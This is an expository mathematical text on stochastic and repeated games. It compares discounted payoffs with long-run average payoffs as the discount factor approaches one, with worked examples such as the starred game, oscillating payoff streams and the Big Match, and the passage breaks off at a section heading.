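# Long-run average payoffs in stochastic and repeated games as the discount factor approaches one

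## Games, infinite histories and the ways of measuring a long-run payoff

In a stochastic game, the same players play in stages, and their choices at each stage affect both their current payoffs and the situation they face next. For example, when countries fish the same waters, each country's catch brings in money this year and leaves fewer fish for everyone next year. Game theorists often assume the stages never end, so they need a way to turn an infinite stream of payoffs into one number. Discounting gives later payoffs less weight, while averaging weights all stages equally and takes the value at which the average settles. The two numbers are often, but not always, close for very patient players, whose discount factor is near one. The equilibria of very patient players can also remain at a distance from those of players who care only about the long-run average.

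Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version, play eventually stops with probability 1. Hoffman and Karp, in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), studied games that never stop. Discounting connects the two versions. A game that stops with probability λ after each stage reaches stage t with probability (1 − λ)^(t−1). Discounting gives the stages of an endless game these same weights, up to a constant.

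### The model

A finite stochastic game has finitely many players and states, finitely many actions for each player in each state, stage payoffs and transition probabilities. An action profile a lists one action for each player. If the state is z and the players choose a, player i receives the stage payoff r^i(z, a), and the next state is z′ with probability q(z′ | z, a). All players see the current state, choose at the same time, and then see what everyone chose. Stage payoffs are bounded because there are finitely many of them.

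A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated game, in which the players face the same payoff table at every stage. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An absorbing state is one that play never leaves, whatever the players do. In *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Renault (2019) marks such states with a star, so 1∗ means that player 1 receives 1 now and at every later stage. One of Renault's small games has only one non-absorbing state. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and the entry is what player 2 pays player 1.

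| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1∗ |
| **B** | 1∗ | 0∗ |

As long as the players choose T and L, player 1 receives 0 and the game stays in the same state. Any other pair of actions fixes the payoff permanently. This "starred game" is easy to solve by hand.

### Histories and strategies

The finite history at stage t is the sequence (z₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, zₜ) of states and action profiles up to the current state. This is all the players know when they choose their actions. A play, or infinite history, is the infinite sequence (z₁, a₁, z₂, a₂, …).

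A behavioural strategy assigns to every finite history a probability distribution over the player's available actions. A Markov strategy is simpler and depends only on the stage number and the current state, while a stationary strategy depends only on the current state. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a single state, so a stationary strategy there is one fixed mixture of the two actions, repeated for ever. The rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever" is neither stationary nor Markov, since it depends on past actions.

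A player could also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing a complete deterministic plan at random before the game starts. Sorin points out in *Classification and Basic Tools* that mixed strategies add nothing here. Because the players forget nothing, Kuhn's theorem implies that every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probabilities over plays whatever the other players do, and the converse also holds.

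### From strategies to a probability measure on plays

A strategy profile (one strategy per player) and a first state together determine the probability of every finite history. A one-player game from Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* illustrates this. It has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, T and B. In either state, T gives a payoff of 1 and B gives 0, and the next state is 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each, whichever action the player chose. Suppose the first state is 1 and the player uses a stationary strategy that plays T with probability 1/3 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2. The first three stages could then go as follows.

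| What happens | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, state 1: action T | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The next state is 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Stage 2, state 2: action B | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| The next state is 1 | 1/2 | 1/48 |
| Stage 3, state 1: action T | 1/3 | 1/144 |

The probabilities of all 32 such three-stage sequences add up to 1. With several players, each action row would contain the product of the players' probabilities, because they randomise independently.

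These probabilities must be consistent from one stage to the next. The first two stages in the table have probability 1/24. Stage 3 can continue them in four ways (state 1 or 2, then T or B), and the resulting histories have probabilities 1/144, 1/72, 1/64 and 1/192, which add up to 1/24. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which Neyman states, if the distributions for successive stages agree in this way, exactly one probability measure on infinite plays matches all of them. Renault compares this to tossing a coin at every stage, which likewise gives a probability distribution over infinite sequences of heads and tails.

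The measure is needed because no finite history determines whether a long-run event occurs, such as the average payoff converging to 1/2. This event occurs if, for every positive integer k, there is some N such that for all n ≥ N the average of the first n payoffs is within 1/k of 1/2. For each k and n, the condition on the average depends on only finitely many stages, and the event combines countably many of these conditions with "and" and "or". The measure is countably additive (the probabilities of countably many disjoint events add up), so the finite-history probabilities determine the probability of the event.

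A property holds almost surely if the set of plays that have it has probability one. In the example, play almost surely reaches state 2, because the probability of having seen only state 1 through stage n is (1/2)^(n−1), which tends to zero. Plays that stay in state 1 for ever exist, but together they have probability zero. Whether a property holds almost surely depends on the probability measure, and hence on the strategy profile and first state.

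### Discounted payoffs and averages

Write g₍t₎ for a player's payoff at stage t, δ for the discount factor and λ = 1 − δ for the discount rate. For a single play the candidates are:

- discounted payoff: λ Σ₍t≥1₎ (1 − λ)^(t−1) g₍t₎
- n-stage average: ḡ₍n₎ = (g₁ + … + g₍n₎) / n
- lower long-run average: lim inf of ḡ₍n₎ as n → ∞
- upper long-run average: lim sup of ḡ₍n₎ as n → ∞

The λ in front of the discounted sum makes a constant stream of 1 worth exactly 1, so that discounted payoffs and averages are on the same scale. If the interest rate per stage is r, then δ = 1/(1 + r). (Readers who go to the papers should watch the names, since Renault and others call λ the discount factor.)

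With λ = 1 − δ, the first N stages carry total weight λ(1 + δ + … + δ^(N−1)) = 1 − δ^N. It takes 7 stages to carry half the weight at δ = 0.9, about 69 at δ = 0.99 and 693 at δ = 0.999. At δ = 0.99, about 229 stages carry nine tenths. The weight on any fixed number of opening stages tends to zero as δ approaches one. But at each δ below one, the player still has an effective horizon of the order of 1/λ stages and cares little about what happens far beyond it. The long-run average has no such horizon, because changing the payoffs in finitely many stages leaves it unchanged.

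Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, shows that any valuation whose weights never increase over time is a mixture of n-stage averages. The discounted payoff is one such mixture, with weight nλ²(1 − λ)^(n−1) on the n-stage average ḡ₍n₎. When λ is small, nearly all of the weight is on averages over many stages.

The lower and upper long-run averages are needed because the n-stage averages may not converge. In an example from the same paper, the payoff is 1 from stage n^n until just before stage (n+1)^(n+1) if n is odd, and 0 if n is even. The average is about 0.12 after 26 stages, 0.91 after 255, 0.07 after 3,124 and 0.94 after 46,655. Each block is so much longer than all the earlier ones combined that it brings the average close to its own payoff, so the lower long-run average is 0 and the upper one is 1.

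### The expected average and the average on one play

Strategies usually involve chance, so measuring a long-run payoff requires both an expectation and an average over time, and their order matters. One can average the expected stage payoffs and study how that average behaves as the number of stages grows, or find the long-run average on each play and then take its expectation.

Neyman separates the two with a different strategy in the same two-state game. The player plays B at stage 1, and the state at stage 2 is then equally likely to be 1 or 2. The strategy divides the stages from then on into blocks that begin at stages 2!, 3!, 4! and so on. If the state at stage 2 is 2, the player plays T throughout the first block, B throughout the second, and keeps alternating. If it is 1, the player starts with B instead and alternates in the same way.

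| Stages so far | Average if the second state was 2 | Average if it was 1 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 23 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 119 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 719 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 5,039 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

At each stage from stage 2 on, the player plays T for exactly one of the two coin results, so the expected stage payoff is 1/2 and the expected average converges to 1/2. But on every play, the realised average oscillates forever, with lower limit 0 and upper limit 1.

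For bounded payoffs Fatou's lemma fixes the order of the four quantities:

E[lim inf ḡ₍n₎] ≤ lim inf E[ḡ₍n₎] ≤ lim sup E[ḡ₍n₎] ≤ E[lim sup ḡ₍n₎].

In the example, the four values are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. If the average converges almost surely, all four are equal. If it might not converge, authors have to choose one. In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman (1982) use the expected lower average to define the undiscounted game.

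### Equilibrium, minmax level and the uniform concepts

An equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players always defecting is an equilibrium at every discount factor δ, because cooperating against a player who always defects only lowers one's own payoff.

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Suppose both players use the trigger rule above, cooperating until someone defects and defecting ever after. In the n-stage game this profile is not an equilibrium, because a player can defect at the last stage and earn 4 instead of 3 without being punished. But that raises the player's average payoff by only 1/n, and no other deviation does better, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium when n ≥ 1/ε. In the discounted game, a defector gets at most (1 − δ)·4 + δ·1 from the moment of defection,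 while continued cooperation gives 3, so the profile is an exact equilibrium whenever δ ≥ 1/3.

A player's minmax level is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who replies as well as possible. Formally, it is the infimum, over the others' strategies, of the supremum of the player's payoff over the player's own strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because the best reply to an opponent who always defects is to defect too. No equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax level, because the player could switch to a better reply.

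A payoff vector is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, a single strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium and gives payoffs within ε of the vector in all sufficiently long n-stage games and in all discounted games with sufficiently small λ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trigger rule makes (3, 3) a uniform equilibrium payoff and constant defection does the same for (1, 1), so a game can have several.

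Sorin states this definition using only n-stage averages. This suffices because, in the mixture formula, averages over fewer than N stages have total weight below N²λ²/2. Any bound that holds for all n ≥ N therefore also holds for the discounted payoff, up to an error that tends to zero as λ does.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the analogous notion is the uniform value, the amount that each side can secure to within ε with one strategy that works for all small λ and all large n. The starred game shows how this differs from solving the game separately for each λ. For a fixed λ, let v be the value, the discounted payoff that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can hold player 1 down to. If the first choices are T and L, the game starts again one stage later and is worth (1 − λ)v. So v equals the value of the one-stage game with rows ((1 − λ)v, 1)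 and (1, 0), which is 1/(2 − (1 − λ)v). The solution is v = 1/(1 + √λ), which is 0.91 at δ = 0.99 and tends to 1 as λ tends to 0. Player 1's optimal strategy plays B at every stage with probability √λ/(1 + √λ), which changes with λ.

Now suppose player 1 plays B with a fixed small probability ε at every stage, whatever the value of λ. Play can end in 0∗ only if player 1 chooses B on the stage when player 2 first chooses R, which has probability at most ε. On average, play reaches an absorbing state after fewer than 1/ε stages of T and L. Player 1 thus secures at least 1 − ε − 1/(εn) in the n-stage game and at least 1 − ε − λ/ε in the discounted game. The stage payoff never exceeds 1, so the uniform value is 1. By Mertens and Neyman's theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a uniform value. A stationary strategy is enough to secure it here, but other games can require far more complicated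 strategies.

### Three questions about patience

Suppose that in the starred game player 2 always plays L, and player 1 plays B with probability p at each stage. The discounted payoff v then satisfies v = p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)v, so v = p/(p + λ − pλ). The three questions about patient players already arise from this formula.

With p fixed at 0.1, the discounted payoff is 0.92 at δ = 0.99 and tends to 1 as δ approaches 1. Player 1 almost surely plays B eventually, so the long-run average payoff is also 1.

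Now suppose that behaviour changes with δ. Let p = λ, so that a more patient player 1 also waits longer before playing B. The discounted payoff becomes 1/(2 − λ), which tends to 1/2 as λ → 0, even though the long-run average is 1 almost surely for every λ. The expected wait of about 1/λ stages grows in proportion to the player's effective horizon, so about half the weight falls on stages that pay nothing. Equilibrium strategies typically change with δ, which makes limits of equilibrium payoffs harder to handle than the payoffs of fixed strategies.

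In the starred game, for any ε > 0, a single strategy is within ε of optimal for every δ close enough to 1. Every finite one-player game has a single pure stationary strategy that is exactly optimal for all λ below some positive threshold, by a theorem of Blackwell that Renault proves in a few lines. The proof compares finitely many strategies whose payoffs are ratios of polynomials in λ, and two such functions can cross only finitely often unless they are identical. With a second player, the optimal probabilities can vary with λ, as √λ/(1 + √λ) does above, and that argument no longer works.

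## Fixed behaviour: when averages and discounted sums have the same limit

Once the players' strategies and the outcomes of all random events are fixed, each player receives a single stream of stage payoffs g₁, g₂, …, all between two fixed bounds. The relation between averages and discounted payoffs can be worked out for one such stream before introducing probability.

### Discounting as an average of averages

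The formula for the discounted payoff as a mixture of n-stage averages, given earlier without its derivation, comes from the way the weights fall. From stage n to stage n + 1 the weight drops by λ²(1 − λ)^(n−1). Since the weights fall to zero in the end, the weight on stage t is the sum of all the drops from stage t onwards. Put that sum in place of the weight and collect the terms by n: the drop after stage n multiplies g₁ + … + g₍n₎, which is n times the n-stage average. Writing D(λ) for the discounted payoff of the stream, this gives

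D(λ) = λ Σ₍t≥1₎ (1 − λ)^(t−1) g₍t₎ = Σ₍n≥1₎ nλ²(1 − λ)^(n−1) ḡ₍n₎.

The weights on the right add up to 1, which can be checked by setting every payoff to 1. For small λ they peak near n = 1/λ, and about 90% of the total weight lies between n = 0.36/λ and n = 4.74/λ. So at δ = 0.99, the discounted payoff is mostly a blend of the averages over the first n stages, with n between 36 and 474.

As noted for the uniform concepts, a bound that holds for all averages from some stage onwards also holds for D(λ), up to an error that vanishes with λ. Taking bounds just below the lower long-run average and just above the upper one gives

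lim inf ḡ₍n₎ ≤ lim inf D(λ) ≤ lim sup D(λ) ≤ lim sup ḡ₍n₎,

with n → ∞ in the outer terms and λ → 0 in the inner ones. If the averages converge, the two ends are equal and the discounted payoffs converge to the same number. Mathematicians call results in this direction Abelian, after Abel's theorem on power series. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, state the chain for streams with a bound on one side only.

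### The converse for bounded streams

Results in the opposite direction, from discounted payoffs to averages, are called Tauberian. They are harder to prove and need an extra condition, such as boundedness. Hardy and Littlewood proved that if a stream is bounded and D(λ) converges as λ → 0, then the averages converge to the same limit.

If payoffs are unbounded, the discounted payoff can converge as δ approaches one even though the average does not. The stream 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, … has discounted payoff 1/(1 + δ)², which tends to 1/4. Its average is 0 after every even number of stages and close to 1/2 after every large odd number.

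Karamata found a short proof in 1930. We rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that D(λ) → v. We write x₍t₎ for δ^(t−1), which falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows.

- Multiply each term of the discounted sum by the k-th power of x₍t₎. The new weights are, up to a constant, those of a player with discount factor δ^(k+1), whose discount rate is about (k + 1)λ. The sum therefore tends to v/(k + 1), which is v times the integral of x^k from 0 to 1.
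- Adding such terms shows that, for every polynomial p, the sum λ Σ x₍t₎ p(x₍t₎) g₍t₎ tends to v times the integral of p.
- With λ = 1/n, the n-stage average has almost exactly this form, except that the place of p belongs to the function f with f(x) = 1/x for x ≥ 1/e and f(x) = 0 below. This is because δ^(t−1) stays above 1/e for roughly the first n stages. The integral of f is 1.
- The function f jumps, so it is not a polynomial, but it fits between two polynomials whose integrals are within ε of 1. Since no payoff is negative, the average lies between the two corresponding sums, which tend to numbers within ε of v.

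The argument gives no useful speed of convergence. It also does not settle what happens when the discounted payoffs *almost* converge, in which case the two valuations can look very different.

### Streams that never settle

Let the payoff be 1 on stages 4^k to 2·4^k − 1, for k = 0, 1, 2, …, and 0 on all other stages. The stream starts with 1 on stage 1, 0 on stages 2 and 3, 1 on stages 4 to 7, and 0 on stages 8 to 15. Each block is twice as long as the one before.

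A block of ones ends at stage 2·4^k − 1, when the total is 1 + 4 + … + 4^k = (4^(k+1) − 1)/3 and the average is close to 2/3. The next block adds nothing to the total, and when it ends at stage 4^(k+1) − 1, the average is exactly 1/3. So the average is 0.669 after 127 stages, 0.333 after 255, 0.667 after 511 and 0.333 after 1,023, and it never stops oscillating.

For the discounted payoff, note that a block of ones from stage a to stage b contributes δ^(a−1) − δ^b. Adding the blocks gives

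D(λ) = (δ − δ² + δ⁴ − δ⁸ + δ¹⁶ − …)/δ.

Hardy showed in 1907 that the series in brackets has no limit as δ approaches one. Keating and Reade (2000), in *Summability of Alternating Gap Series*, calculated that it oscillates around 1/2 with amplitude 2/√(ln 2 · sinh(π²/ln 2)), about 0.00275. The pattern repeats each time 1/λ quadruples. The discounted payoff therefore moves between about 0.497 and 0.503. It is 0.4974 at δ = 0.99932, 0.5028 at δ = 0.99966 and 0.4973 at δ = 0.99983.

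The mixture formula explains why the movement is so small. Most of the weight lies on averages whose lengths differ by a factor of up to 13, and the average completes a full swing each time the number of stages quadruples. The mixture therefore covers nearly two full swings, whose highs and lows almost cancel.

This makes numerical evidence misleading. The discounted payoff has no limit as δ approaches one, and the averages range over a third of the payoff scale. Yet the discounted payoffs at δ = 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 are 0.499, 0.501 and 0.502, from which someone might reasonably conclude that the limit is 1/2.

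Longer blocks remove the cancellation. For a block that runs from about stage L to about stage M, with ρ = M/L, Bishop and colleagues compute the discount factor that puts the most weight on the block. That weight is ρ^(−1/(ρ−1)) · (1 − 1/ρ), which is 25% for ρ = 2, 70% for ρ = 10, 94% for ρ = 100 and 99% for ρ = 1,000. In a stream whose blocks begin at stages 2!, 3!, 4!, …, as in Neyman's two-state example, ρ grows without bound. Some discount factors arbitrarily close to one therefore put nearly all the weight on a single block, so the discounted payoffs swing between 0 and 1 as the averages do.

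The two valuations can also have the same upper limit but different lower limits. In another of Bishop and colleagues' streams, the payoff is 0 from stage k! until just before stage 2·k!, for every k, and 1 otherwise. At the end of a late block of zeros, about half of all payoffs so far have been 0, so the lower limit of the averages is 1/2. But a block with ρ = 2 never has more than a quarter of the discounted weight, and the other blocks of zeros are too far away to matter, so the lower discounted limit is 3/4.

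| Stream | Range of the averages in the long run | Range of the discounted payoffs as δ → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff switches between 1 and 0 after each square number of stages | converge to 1/2 | converge to 1/2 |
| Each block twice as long as the last | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.497 to 0.503 |
| 0 from k! to 2·k! − 1, otherwise 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 to 1 |
| Blocks beginning at factorials | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

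The stream in the top row also comes from Keating and Reade. Its blocks grow too, but their lengths shrink towards zero relative to the time already elapsed, so no single block can change the average much.

A simple game can generate all of these streams. It has one player, one state and two actions, one paying 1 and the other paying 0. Every sequence of zeros and ones is a play of this game, and the player can produce it with a Markov strategy that depends only on the stage number.

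### From one stream to random plays

Suppose the players use a strategy profile that does not change with δ. The profile and the first state determine a probability measure on plays, and each play has a stream of payoffs within the same bounds. The Abelian and Tauberian theorems therefore apply to each play separately. On any play, the averages converge if and only if the discounted payoffs converge as λ → 0, and the two limits are then equal.

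So the averages converge almost surely if and only if the discounted payoffs do. The condition on the measure is that it gives probability one to the set of plays whose averages converge. When it does, the bounded convergence theorem, which lets one exchange limits and expectations for bounded quantities, carries the result over to expected payoffs:

lim E[ḡ₍n₎] = lim E[D(λ)] = E[lim ḡ₍n₎].

This argument no longer applies when players change their strategies with δ, as good play in the Big Match requires, because each δ then gives a different measure.

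The expected stage payoffs E[g₁], E[g₂], … are also a bounded stream, so the expected averages converge if and only if the expected discounted payoffs do. This statement is weaker than the one for individual plays and gives no information about what happens on any one of them.

Neyman's two-state example showed such a gap, and the one-state game with actions paying 1 and 0 gives a simpler example. The player tosses a fair coin to choose the action at stage 1. If the payoff is 1, the player then follows the stream with doubling blocks. If it is 0, the player follows the same stream with ones and zeros swapped. The expected payoff is 1/2 at every stage, but on both possible plays the average payoff keeps oscillating between about 1/3 and 2/3.

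If the player instead tosses a new fair coin at every stage, the expected payoff is again 1/2 at every stage, but the average now converges to 1/2 almost surely, by the ordinary law of large numbers. The two strategies have the same expected stage payoffs but differ in how payoffs at different stages depend on each other, which is specified by the measure on whole plays.

### Measures under which averages settle

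The most useful sufficient condition in games is stationary play with finitely many states. If every player uses a stationary strategy, the next state depends only on the current one, so the states form a finite Markov chain. The chain almost surely enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Within the class, the fraction of time spent in each state converges almost surely, and so does the average payoff. This is true even if the chain is periodic. For example, if play alternates between a state with payoff 1 and a state with payoff 0, the average tends to 1/2.

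In Neyman's two-state game, each state is equally likely at every stage after the first. With the stationary strategy that plays T with probability 1/3 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2, the average converges almost surely to (1/3 + 3/4)/2 = 13/24.

With several recurrent classes, the long-run average is random. Suppose both players in the starred game choose each action with probability 1/2 at every stage. Each stage then leads to 1∗ with probability 1/2, to 0∗ with probability 1/4, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The long-run average is therefore 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. The expected discounted payoff is 2/(3 + λ), which tends to 2/3, the expected long-run average.

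The same reasoning applies to players with finite memory. A player using the trigger rule in the prisoner's dilemma has to remember only whether anyone has ever defected. If the state includes this fact, the rule becomes a stationary strategy in a slightly larger game that still has finitely many states.

It matters that the state space is finite. Bishop and colleagues take states 0, 1, 2, …, let play move from each state to the next with certainty, and set the payoff in state n to the corresponding term of any stream they choose. The only strategy in this process is stationary, yet it produces the chosen stream of payoffs, whether or not that stream converges.

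Ergodic theory provides a more general condition, which is that the measure is stationary. The shift removes the first stage from a play, and a measure is stationary if play from stage 2 onwards has the same distribution as play from stage 1. A stationary strategy does not by itself produce a stationary measure. For a stationary measure, Birkhoff's ergodic theorem implies that the averages of every bounded measurable function of the play converge almost surely. The limit may again be random, but it is constant if the measure is ergodic, which means that every event unaffected by the shift has probability 0 or 1.

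Plays of a game are rarely stationary in this sense, because the game starts in a given state and may leave it for good, but asymptotic mean stationarity, a weaker property, is enough. A measure P has this property if, for every event B, the probability that the play from stage t onwards lies in B, averaged over the first n stages t, converges as n grows. The limits form a stationary measure, called the stationary mean in *The ergodic decomposition of asymptotically mean stationary random sources* (2008). That paper also splits such measures into ergodic parts, which are analogous to the recurrent classes of a Markov chain. When the long-run average is random, its value depends on which part the play belongs to.

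*Characterization of Information Channels for Asymptotic Mean Stationarity and Stochastic Stability* (2012) notes that processes whose probabilities repeat in a fixed cycle also have the property. So does the starred game with stationary strategies, although its early stages are very different from its later ones.

The averages of every bounded measurable function converge almost surely if and only if the measure is asymptotically mean stationary. This is the main one of several necessary and sufficient conditions for the ergodic theorem that Gray and Kieffer (1980) gave in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*. Kieffer and Rahe (1982) restate it in *A Pointwise Ergodic Theorem for Transformations Whose Orbits Contain or Are Contained in the Orbits of a Measure-Preserving Transformation*. One proof of sufficiency, in the lecture notes *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem*, cuts the infinite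 sequence into non-overlapping blocks, shows that each block behaves well, and concludes that the whole sequence does too.

The player who tosses one coin and then follows a stream with doubling blocks must therefore violate the condition. If the current state records how the coin fell, the violation comes from the event "the coin gave 1, and the current payoff is 1". This event has probability 1/2 on stages 4^k to 2·4^k − 1 and probability 0 on all others, so the running average of its probabilities oscillates between 1/6 and 1/3.

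Asymptotic mean stationarity is a stronger condition than necessary for the convergence of payoffs alone. If both actions pay 1, the average payoff is 1 even when the player switches between them so erratically that the frequency of each action does not converge. The exact requirement for one player's payoff is still the one above, that the average payoff converges with probability one.

### Replacing realised payoffs by conditional expectations

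Arbitrary strategies can depend on the whole past, and then neither Markov chains nor stationary measures may be available. One law of large numbers still holds. Let m₍t₎ be the expected payoff at stage t given the finite history up to that point, that is, given the current state and everything the players have done so far. The difference d₍t₎ = g₍t₎ − m₍t₎ is the luck of that stage's randomisation. Given the past, its expectation is zero, which makes the running total of the differences a martingale. The martingale law of large numbers then states that

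(d₁ + … + d₍n₎)/n → 0 almost surely,

whatever strategies the players use.

To prove this, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The differences at two separate stages are uncorrelated, because the later one has expectation zero given everything that came before it. Each has variance at most 1/4, so their average over n stages has variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average exceeds ε in size is at most 1/(4nε²). The sum of these bounds over n = 1, 4, 9, 16, … is finite, so almost surely only finitely many of the averages at those stages exceed ε in size. Between consecutive squares there are so few stages, relative to the number already played, that the change in the average tends to zero.

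The bound also implies that, after 10,000 stages, the difference between the average realised payoff and the average conditional expectation has a standard deviation of at most 0.005.

Therefore, on almost every play, the realised averages converge if and only if the averages of the m₍t₎ converge, and the limits are the same. By the Abelian theorem, the discounted sum of the d₍t₎ also vanishes as λ → 0, so m₍t₎ can replace the realised payoff in both valuations. This often simplifies the analysis, because m₍t₎ depends only on the state and the players' mixed actions, not on the noise of the current stage.

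But the law does not guarantee that the average converges. If the player tosses a new coin at every stage, m₍t₎ is always 1/2 and the average payoff almost surely converges to 1/2. If the player tosses a single coin at the start, the toss determines every later choice, so m₍t₎ equals the realised payoff from stage 2 on, and replacing the payoffs with m₍t₎ changes nothing. An intermediate case is a player who chooses the action paying 1 with probability 2/3 on the blocks of ones and 1/3 on the blocks of zeros. The average of the m₍t₎ then swings between 4/9 and 5/9, so the average payoff almost surely does too.

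### One decision-maker

Blackwell's theorem, introduced earlier, gives a single player with finitely many states and actions one pure stationary strategy that is optimal for all small λ. Its proof needs discounted payoffs to be ratios of polynomials in λ, and a system of linear equations shows that they are. A pure stationary strategy, often called a policy in this setting, names one action for each state. Let A be the matrix of transition probabilities under a given policy, r the vector of its stage payoffs and v the vector of its discounted payoffs, with one entry per starting state. Today's payoff has weight λ and everything after it has weight 1 − λ, so

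v = λr + (1 − λ)Av, or (I − (1 − λ)A)v = λr,

where I is the identity matrix. Solving these linear equations expresses each discounted payoff as one polynomial in λ divided by another.

For each λ some policy is optimal, and the same policy stays optimal for all λ below the smallest positive value at which the payoffs of any two policies cross. Blackwell proved in 1962 that this policy can also be the same for every starting state. Because the policy is fixed and stationary, its average payoffs converge to the same limit as its discounted payoffs.

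A five-state example in Renault's tutorial shows where the threshold can lie. The player starts in state k₁ and can either go to k₅ and return to k₁, with payoffs of 1 and then 0, or leave through k₂ and k₃, with a payoff of 1 three times and then 0 forever.

Alternating for ever gives the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, with discounted payoff λ/(1 − δ²) = 1/(2 − λ). Leaving at once gives 1 − δ³. Alternating gives the larger payoff exactly when δ² + δ³ > 1, which means δ above about 0.755. A less patient player should leave at once. For δ above this threshold, the value of the game is 1/(2 − λ), which tends to 1/2 as δ tends to 1.

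No policy of this kind exists for long finite horizons. With 101 stages, the best plan is to alternate until stage 99 and then leave, collecting 1 at each of the last three stages for a total of 52. Alternating to the end gives 51. With 103 stages, the player should leave at stage 101, and the best stage to leave is different for each odd horizon. As Renault notes, no strategy, even one that depends on the past, is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons. The discounted game has no last stage, so the player faces the same problem at each return to k₁ as at the start.

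Alternating for ever ignores the deadline, but its total is exactly 1 below the best for every horizon of n ≥ 3 stages, so its average is within 1/n of the best average. For every ε > 0, it is therefore ε-optimal at all horizons beyond 1/ε. The average and discounted values also have the same limit, although exact optimality carries over to only one of the two valuations.

More generally, Bishop and colleagues cite a result of Feinberg for one-player problems with finitely many states and any number of actions. The best value a player can achieve is the same whether one measures a strategy by the lower or upper limit of its expected averages or of its expected discounted payoffs. This helps in checking equilibria because, if everyone else plays stationary strategies, a player thinking of deviating faces a one-player problem with finitely many states. The deviator can play in factorial blocks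 and make the average oscillate forever, but the upper limit of the expected averages will exceed what some steady policy secures by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

With infinitely many states, these limits may not exist. Neyman's *Stochastic Games: Existence of the Minmax* describes a game in which the player makes one decision, at the first stage, between two complementary payoff streams with factorial blocks. A player who knows the horizon picks whichever stream will have the higher average when play ends. The best n-stage average therefore keeps moving between 1/2 and 1 as n grows, and the best discounted payoff does the same as δ approaches one.

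The two valuations still fail together in that game, and Lehrer and Sorin (1992) proved that they always succeed or fail together in one-player problems, whatever the set of states. The best n-stage averages converge uniformly, meaning at a common speed for all starting states, if and only if the best discounted payoffs do, and the limits are then the same. *One simple remark concerning the uniform value* (Khlopin, 2018) extends the equivalence from values to strategies. Suppose that the best values converge uniformly, and that both they and the payoffs of a given strategy can be computed stage by stage, from the current payoff and the value of what follows. Then the strategy's shortfall from the best n-stage average vanishes uniformly as n grows if and only if its shortfall from the best discounted payoff vanishes as λ → 0. Khlopin leaves open whether this equivalence holds when the best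 values do not converge uniformly.

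## The Big Match: why good play changes with the discount factor

By Blackwell's theorem, a single decision-maker has one stationary strategy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to one. This can fail when there is an opponent. The standard example is the Big Match, in which each player has two actions. At every stage, player 1 tries to predict whether player 2 will choose L or R, and receives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Player 1 predicts R by playing row B, and the game then continues. If player 1 instead predicts L by playing row T, the payoff from that prediction is repeated at every later stage.

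| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1∗ | 0∗ |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |

Gillette introduced the game in 1957, in the first work on stochastic games with long-run average payoffs. It was unclear how much player 1 could secure in the long run until Blackwell and Ferguson found the answer in 1968. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002), in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, contrast this delay with the simplicity of the game. Coulomb (2010), in *A note on 'Big Match'*, later gave a very simple proof that the value exists. Kohlberg extended the result in 1974 to all finite zero-sum games with a single non-absorbing state, and Mertens and Neyman later extended it to all finite zero-sum stochastic games.

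### The discounted game

Player 2 can simply choose L and R with probability 1/2 each at every stage. The expected stage payoff is then always 1/2, whatever player 1 does, so player 1 cannot get more than 1/2 under any discount factor or over any number of stages.

Player 1 can secure exactly 1/2 in the discounted game. Suppose the open game is worth 1/2 and player 1 chooses T with probability p. The payoff is then

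- against L: p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)/2
- against R: (1 − p)(λ + (1 − λ)/2) = (1 − p)(1 + λ)/2.

The two payoffs are equal when p = λ(1 − p), which gives p = λ/(1 + λ). Both are then 1/2, so the value is 1/2 for every λ. At each stage, player 1 should choose T with probability 1/101 when δ = 0.99 and 1/1,001 when δ = 0.999.

The n-stage game also has value 1/2, but there the probability of playing T depends on how many stages remain. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2023), in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, give this probability as 1/(j + 1) when j stages remain. In a game of 100 stages, it rises from 1/101 at the first stage to 1/2 at the last.

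In both versions player 1 has to know how long the future is.

### What happens when the discount factor is wrong

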